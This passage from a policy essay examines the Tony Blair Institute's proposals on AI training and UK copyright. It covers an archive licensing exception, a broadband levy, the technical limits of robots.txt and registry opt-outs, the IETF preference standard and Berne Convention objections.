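TBI takes the opposite approach to the archive problem, proposing a one-off exception that would let the big rights holders license 75 years of old material to AI developers without asking everyone else who has rights in it. A broadcaster, for example, could sell access to its old dramas without tracing each writer, actor and composer. TBI argues that without the exception, nobody will license this material, and Britain will lose the chance to influence what models learn about its culture.

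The argument has some merit. Much of the material is not on the open web, so developers can't scrape it, and contributors whom nobody can find earn nothing while an archive stays closed. But TBI's plan includes no duty to share the income with contributors. TBI admits that the plan might look like "a significant giveaway to large content distributors" and replies that the issue is about more than winners and losers. Elsewhere in the report, it warns that policies to protect "rights holders" can entrench existing hierarchies between them and creators, and that warning applies to this plan. Guaranteeing contributors a share, and letting those who come forward opt out, would meet much of the objection.

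The archive exception is TBI's own idea and has to be judged on its merits, although TBI repeatedly says it comes from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In that plan, which the government commissioned from Matt Clifford, recommendation 13 is for a "copyright-cleared" set of British media that could be licensed internationally. It suggests working with bodies such as the BBC, the British Library and the National Archives. The plan mentions no 75-year period and no exception for major rights holders, and clearing copyright ordinarily means getting the permissions that TBI wants to do without. In its response to the plan (2025), the government only "partially" agreed with the recommendation.

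### Does a model learn as a reader does?

TBI argues that developers owe nothing for training, just as the many office workers who read the news and then sell their general knowledge, including what they learned from the paper, owe the newspaper nothing beyond the price of access. It adds that nobody expected Tracey Emin to reimburse Louise Bourgeois after seeing Bourgeois's work at the Tate in 1995. In a transcript published by the UK Parliament, a technology witness made the same point to the Lords committee, describing training as "permission to learn on a machine-level scale".

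The comparison is right in one important respect, because copyright protects how an author expresses facts and ideas, not the facts and ideas themselves. Rights holders therefore can't charge for everything a model learns from their work.

Newton-Rex found the comparison shocking because machine learning can scale so much further than human learning, according to The Digital Insider's *Tony Blair Institute AI copyright report sparks backlash*. In an afternoon, a model can produce the few hundred works that an artist inspired by Bourgeois might make in a lifetime, and it can do so for millions of customers, some of whom would otherwise have hired an artist. The law essay *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* starts from the same difference in speed and cost, and proposes a new "learnright" that would let copyright holders charge for AI training.

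I think a simpler objection is that the office worker doesn't copy the newspaper. TBI's analogy defends learning, but the legal dispute is mostly about the copying that comes first. A worker who downloaded the newspaper's whole archive to build a commercial product would need a licence too. Atkinson's *Unfair Learning* makes the broader point that every argument for letting AI companies use works freely applies at least as well to people, so accepting it would mean that almost nobody had to pay for copyright works again. TBI itself says that a developer's stored library of web pages "would amount to an illegal copy in the true sense".

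If developers owe payment because their models compete with the people whose work they learned from, the developer of a song generator should pay, and the developer of a system that looks for new drugs in old papers perhaps should not. TBI briefly considers a rule like this, which would extend Britain's "fair dealing" exceptions to AI training, but only for models that don't damage the rights holder's market. It worries that this would bring years of uncertainty and expensive litigation. The rule still fits the moral argument for payment better than letting everyone train for free or requiring licences for everything.

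### The profit prediction

TBI's other reason is that it expects models trained on public data to make little long-term profit to share. Most chatbots and image generators have a free version, competition is fierce, and the cost of training and running models is falling. TBI expects the money to come from applications built on these models and from private data, which developers will license. In response, Newton-Rex points to the sums that companies such as OpenAI have raised.

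His reply doesn't refute the prediction, because fundraising isn't profit and investors can be wrong, but it does show that people with a lot to lose are betting against it. The companies that train the models also sell many of the applications, so a developer could give its model away and still make money from the applications that the training data made possible.

Companies with low profit margins still have to pay their suppliers, and AI developers pay for chips and electricity whether or not they make money. If future profits are that uncertain, that is an argument for revenue-sharing deals like the one for 800,000 songs, under which developers pay little if they earn little.

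### A levy on phone and broadband bills

Although TBI denies that developers owe payment for training, it wants creators to get some money. It proposes a small levy on internet connections, partly to help the creative industries adapt and partly to reduce the risk that a court would find the exception incompatible with the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. TBI calculates the yield from these figures:

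| | Subscriptions | Average monthly bill | Total spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile plans | 116.1m | £20 | £27.9bn |
| Broadband lines | 28.5m | £50 | £17.1bn |
| Both | | | £45.0bn |

A levy of 0.1% would raise about £45m a year. Reaching TBI's target of £200m would take a rate of about 0.44%, which would add 31p a month to the combined £70 bill of someone with one mobile plan and one broadband line. The sums are correct, but 31p slightly understates the cost because there are about four mobile plans for every broadband line. £200m comes to roughly 58p a month per broadband line, although businesses would pay some of that. The 116.1 million mobile plans also include connections between machines. If those cost much less than £20 a month, as seems likely, the levy would raise less or need a higher rate.

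TBI settled on charging consumers through a broadband levy after ruling out the alternatives. Shoppers could avoid a levy on devices by buying them abroad, as they can with the private-copying levies that some countries charge. A tax on AI companies might deter start-ups, would require a legal definition of AI and could anger the US government. Consumers can't buy their broadband connections abroad, and relatively few companies sell them. TBI also argues that consumers ultimately use AI, and that people with bigger data bills probably use more of it, though it concedes that no public data show this.

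These reasons show that the levy would be easy to collect, but they don't explain why people who never use a chatbot should pay for what companies such as OpenAI copied. Newton-Rex objects that the cost would fall on households instead of AI companies. TBI warns in its report that a broad consumer tax to fund artists could be regressive, because artists tend to come from better-off families. It suggests exempting broadband packages for low-income households, which would help. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) instead proposes requiring developers to pay, and to open their records to audit, as a condition of training and deploying AI in Britain. This would charge the companies that ought to pay, but it would face the American opposition that TBI was trying to avoid.

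The money would go first to a new Centre for AI and Creative Industries, which would train artists, bring them together with technologists and provide computing power for openly licensed models. TBI cites a survey in which 96% of artists had received no AI training. Newton-Rex says that "no one has asked for" such a centre, but a group of academics and professionals wrote to the then chancellor, Rishi Sunak, in 2020 to ask for one. Still, it is fair to say that creators were asking for consent and payment, which a training centre would not provide.

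He also says that the revenue wouldn't go to creators, but some of it could. TBI would pass what was left after the Centre had its share to collecting societies or to bodies such as Arts Council England, and suggests that artists who don't opt out might get a reward. It promises that "hundreds of millions of pounds" would be left, but a levy that raises £200m a year in total can't leave that much in one year. TBI doesn't say how many years it has in mind or what the Centre would cost.

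Even the full £200m would come to only about £700 each if shared equally among the 130,000 authors and 150,000 visual artists behind the CLA's and DACS's figures, with nothing left for musicians, actors or the Centre. Selhi put the average earnings of the artists she represents at around £12,500 a year, so £700 would be welcome. But they would receive it whether or not developers had used their work, and it would give them no say over whether developers could use it.

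## Would an opt-out give artists control?

The opt-out was meant to give artists a say over their work, which a levy would not give them. "Control" was the first of the government's three aims, and the Tony Blair Institute claims that an exception with an opt-out would give rights holders "increased control of how their data are used".

Ed Newton-Rex called this misleading in the reply The Digital Insider reported. He argued that British law already requires a licence, so an opt-out would reduce artists' control because some rights holders would inevitably miss their chance to object. Writer Beware's *Turning Copyright on Its Head* (2025), a blog post for authors, makes the same complaint. According to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Government’s proposed ‘opt-out’ model for training AI* (2025), Cambridge researchers wrote that the model goes against the spirit of copyright law.

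Newton-Rex is right about the law. TBI is comparing an opt-out with current practice, in which developers train abroad and British copyright "does little to protect rights holders from generative AI". That's a fair description, but the exception wouldn't fix the problem. Anyone can already post a notice telling AI companies not to use their work. Any extra control would have to come from better technical tools and more disclosure, and the government could introduce both without an exception. The UK Government says that technical tools have a role under all four of its options.

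### One song at five web addresses

Most opt-outs today use a file called robots.txt. A crawler, the software that visits web pages automatically, is supposed to read this file first and obey it, but compliance is voluntary. Each rule applies to one crawler, or to all of them, and lists the pages it may or may not visit. TBI's file lets every crawler read every page, while Newton-Rex's bars several AI crawlers from his whole site.

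The rules block crawlers by name, not by purpose. A singer who wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data has to find out which crawlers collect training data, list each one and keep the list up to date as companies launch more. TBI calls this "time-consuming and error prone". Some crawlers also serve more than one purpose. When TBI was writing in 2025, a website could refuse Google's crawlers for AI-only products such as Gemini, but the crawler behind Google Search also supplied Google's AI summaries. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, went further, saying that publishers who opt out of training also opt out of being findable online. The Gemini example shows that this claim is too strong, though it was a fair complaint about the summaries.

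The bigger problem is that robots.txt applies only to the site it is on, while copyright protects a work wherever it is copied. Suppose the singer blocks AI crawlers on her own website. The same recording is also on a streaming service, in a fan's video on social media and in a wedding film on the videographer's site, and the words are on a lyrics site. Her file covers only the copy on her own website, and the people who run the other four sites decide whether crawlers may read theirs. Rasin (2025) gives a similar example of an artist whose pictures end up on Instagram.

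She could put the opt-out in the file itself, as metadata that travels with each copy. But platforms often strip metadata out, and the person who typed out the lyrics never had the file. Recognition software does better with recordings. The record labels' trade body, the BPI, pointed out that Stable Audio Open's developers used it to remove copyright music from a dataset before training. Newton-Rex objects that such software can't reliably identify a composition in a different recording, or lyrics on a page.

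The song may also have several owners. If the songwriter opts out and the label doesn't, it is unclear whether a developer may use the recording. If the label owns the recording, only the label may have the right to opt out. TBI says it uses "creators" and "rights holders" interchangeably except where the difference is essential. The difference is essential here because an opt-out could work perfectly for a label and still give the singer no control.

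An opt-out can also fail because of timing. Developers who start from a list of links, such as the LAION collections, may download the works months after the list was made. If the list dates from January and the singer opts out in April, a developer who downloads in June without checking again will still take the song.

### TBI's remedies

TBI accepts most of this and calls the mismatch between web addresses and works "the fundamental problem with opt-outs". It proposes a standard that would let websites refuse crawlers according to their purpose, alongside opt-outs attached to individual works. Developers would also have a duty to check whether the rights holder had opted out elsewhere, so they could no longer use the song just because they found it on a page with no opt-out.

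Registries of opted-out works would make that check possible. The company Spawning runs one, Do Not Train, in which artists tag copies of their work around the web. Developers can then check a web address against it with a line of code. This would give the singer much more control than robots.txt does, but she would have to find the wedding film before she could tag it. TBI says existing tools mostly solve this problem and gives the example of Content ID, but that checks videos on YouTube and wouldn't find a film on the videographer's own site. TBI leaves open who would run the registries. It praises Spawning's tools, and it thanks the company's Mat Dryhurst for his input.

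To deal with the delay, TBI wants developers to check opt-outs every time they train a model. They could keep copies only of works they had licensed, which implies downloading everything else again for each new model. OpenAI told the government that late opt-outs would create "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". This is a serious objection to removing works from finished models, but a weaker objection to checking a registry before training a new model.

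### The missing standard

TBI was counting on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard, to produce a standard based on the purpose for which content is used. The IETF set up a working group in January 2025 and expected to finish that year. When the group asked for final comments in September, several participants raised fundamental objections, as the chairs explained in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). One objection was that AI is a technique rather than a purpose. Search engines use it throughout, so a publisher who refused "AI" might refuse far more than it meant to. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) describes another dispute, over whether the standard should cover uses other than training.

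The group moved its deadline to August 2026 and removed many of the disputed terms. That month's draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has only two categories, search and training models that generate content. The singer could at last allow search and refuse training, but she could not separately refuse AI summaries. The group had not agreed on the draft. The draft also states that the standard does not ensure that anyone follows the preferences.

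Even a finished standard would provide only part of what TBI wants, because the group's charter, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes registries, technical enforcement and the auditing of training data.

If a website doesn't state a preference, the draft records it as "unknown". Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should do then, so the law has to settle it. British law currently treats "unknown" as a refusal of commercial training, but the opt-out exception would treat it as permission.

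### Finding out what developers used

The singer also needs some way of knowing whether a developer respected her opt-out. TBI suggests combining three kinds of transparency:

- **Passive:** developers list their sources. TBI thinks publishing every web address would be too expensive for small firms and of little use to rights holders, who would have to search the lists of tens of thousands of models. It prefers a tool on the developer's website that shows whether the developer's software could have collected a given page.
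- **Attribution:** outsiders test a finished model for signs that it learned from a particular work. Strong results could support a legal claim.
- **Regulatory:** officials inspect a developer's code and databases in private.

The website tool would show what a developer's rules allow, not what the developer took, and the singer would have to know the address of every copy of the song. Attribution could reveal that a model had learned from the song wherever the developer found it, but the music tool TBI recommends was still "forthcoming" when TBI wrote. Private inspection looks the most useful because it doesn't depend on the developer's word, but TBI admits that some governments won't have the staff to read hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

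techUK's conditions for accepting an opt-out are narrower, as Walker and Verseckaite set them out:

| | TBI | techUK |
|---|---|---|
| When to check for an opt-out | Every time a developer trains | When a developer takes in the data |
| Copies on other sites | A duty to check for opt-outs elsewhere | "Reasonable efforts", which the law should define |
| Standards | Government coordinates the adoption of one international standard | Industry leads, building on existing protocols |
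| Disclosure | Some public disclosure, attribution tools and private inspection | "Meaningful yet proportionate" |

How much control an opt-out would give artists depends largely on how the law would define "reasonable efforts". Developers are right to want a definition, because they can't design software around an open-ended duty. But if they only had to read the robots.txt file of the site where they found a work, a developer could take the song from the wedding film and still comply, and the singer would control only one copy in five.

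### Who opts out, and who doesn't

Newton-Rex's main evidence that opt-outs fail is that few people use them. He cites figures from July 2024 by Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites. Of the 100 most-visited sites on its network, 16% blocked AI crawlers, as did 8.8% of the top 1,000. He also cites the trade publication Music Ally for the figure that only 10% of the music library AudioSparx's members opted out of a training deal with Stability AI when given the choice. Yet 95% of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in an Australian and New Zealand poll said AI developers must ask permission. Newton-Rex concludes that most people don't realise they can opt out.

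These figures don't quite prove it. Cloudflare counted websites, including those of shops and hotels, and plenty of these businesses are presumably happy for a chatbot to have information about them. AudioSparx's members were opting out of a commercial deal, so some may have stayed in for the money. Most of the visual artists that DACS surveyed would license their work if paid.

He has better evidence that big organisations with technical staff and something to sell are much more likely to opt out than everyone else. In the Cloudflare data, blocking falls from 40% of the top ten sites to 3% of the top million. A Data Provenance Initiative study he also cites found restrictions on 25% of the data from the highest-quality sources in some training sets, but on only 5% of the data overall.

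The Cloudflare figures are also out of date. In July 2025 the company launched a service that blocks AI crawlers by default on websites it hosts, and according to its data for that year, robots.txt files fully blocked AI crawlers more often than any other kind. So take-up depends heavily on who sets the default. The UK Government could not say whether so many people would opt out that little would change, as some developers predicted, or so few that the exception would work much like the broad one and small creators would lose the most.

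An opt-out exception gives developers a lot of new material only if many people don't opt out. Some of those people won't mind, and it's a real benefit if developers can use their work without tracking them down. But nobody knows how many wouldn't mind and how many would object if they knew their work was being used.

Opting out also takes work. Newton-Rex has published music on MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Spotify and several other services, sheet music through two publishers, and articles in newspapers and journals. He would have to opt out across all of these, then do the same for everything new. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the government that opting out large volumes of work would be "impossible" for individuals. TBI wants one-click tools, and some website hosts already offer a tick box. These are useful on a creator's own site, but they don't cover copies elsewhere.

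An opt-out also doesn't remove a work from a model that was already trained on it. TBI says this matters little because people soon stop using old models, citing GPT-3.5 as an example. That's a reasonable answer for models that a company runs itself and can switch off, but not for open models, which anyone can download and keep. Newton-Rex adds that developers use older models to generate training data for newer ones, so a work can keep influencing models long after its owner has opted out.

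Opt-outs cause problems for developers too. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025), the Glasgow centre's response to the consultation, concludes that they are technically difficult, raise costs and create hurdles for new companies. The Startup Coalition also worried that small firms would find compliance harder than large ones. CREATe would keep permission as the default but allow all research before a product reaches the market. Once it did, developers would need licences and would have to disclose what they had used. CREATe also proposes giving authors and performers a right to a share of the licensing money that publishers and producers negotiate. The singer whose label owns her recording would then be paid, but she still could not block its use.

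### The government's view of the tools

In March 2026 the UK Government concluded that opt-out tools were improving quickly but did not yet meet all rights holders' needs, and that it was still hard to get people to adopt and obey them. A musician has little reason to label her files if streaming services remove the labels, and the services have little reason to keep the labels if AI developers ignore them. News publishers also complained that some AI crawlers are disguised as human readers.

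As with disclosure, officials offered to work on best practice but proposed no new rules for now. The EU has gone further by requiring companies that sign its AI code of practice to obey robots.txt and recognise opt-outs in metadata, and the European Commission has paid for a study of a central registry. The UK Government expects British rights holders to benefit somewhat, because developers will probably use the same systems everywhere. If so, the singer may get better opt-out tools even if Britain doesn't adopt the exception.

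### Two problems with the Berne Convention

TBI concedes that even a well-designed opt-out might fail in court. One reason is the Berne Convention's three-step test, which bars exceptions that conflict with a work's normal exploitation. TBI calls it "debatable" whether an exception that pays rights holders nothing would pass, and notes that an earlier British exception for private copying was struck down because it came without a levy. The test becomes harder to pass as more developers pay for training data, because selling that data then looks more like a normal way to exploit a work.

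Under the Convention, the enjoyment and exercise of copyright also "shall not be subject to any formality", so an author owns the copyright in her book without registering it. Requiring her to post a machine-readable notice to stop developers copying it looks a lot like a formality. Supporters can answer that she keeps her copyright either way and that the notice only switches off an exception, as it does in the EU. But TBI's own remedy, a registry, weakens that answer, because having to join one is closer to compulsory registration than adding a line to robots.txt is. The broad exception has no opt-out, so it avoids this objection, but it would probably do worse on the three-step test.

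TBI expects rights holders to seek judicial review and warns that they could get the whole scheme overturned. The risk is real if ministers create the exception through regulations, but much smaller if Parliament passes an Act, because British courts can't strike down an Act for breaching a treaty.

### The human rights letter

In September 2025 the FAC's chief executive, David Martin, joined Elton John, Kate Bush, Paul McCartney and many others in writing to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. The signatories accused the government of breaching creators' human rights by refusing to make existing copyright law enforceable (full text in Complete Music Update, *Open letter from UK creators to Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI*, 2025). They cited the Berne Convention's ban on formalities, a United Nations covenant that protects authors' interests in their work, and the right to peaceful enjoyment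 of possessions under the European Convention on Human Rights. A footnote in the original letter, published by AOP (2025), the online publishers' association, cites a case confirming that "possessions" include copyright.

The letter's signatories asked ministers why they would not enforce the current law, and wrote that they were not asking for an explanation of the ministers' preferred option, the opt-out. Their reasoning would still apply to an opt-out, because it would require authors to assert a claim, and the signatories described authors' protection as a basic entitlement that "does not need to be asserted or claimed".

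The letter's legal argument is less certain than its tone suggests. The European Convention lets a state interfere with property in the public interest, so it doesn't rule out every copyright exception, although the signatories argue that creators must then receive meaningful compensation. They also quote ministers as saying that most of the copying has happened in other countries, where Britain has little power to enforce its copyright law.

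The FAC does not appear to have published a reply to TBI's report. Newton-Rex, who also signed the letter, did reply, but he speaks for Fairly Trained, not the FAC. But the FAC insists on explicit consent, which is hard to reconcile with TBI's proposal because an opt-out treats everyone who does nothing as having consented.
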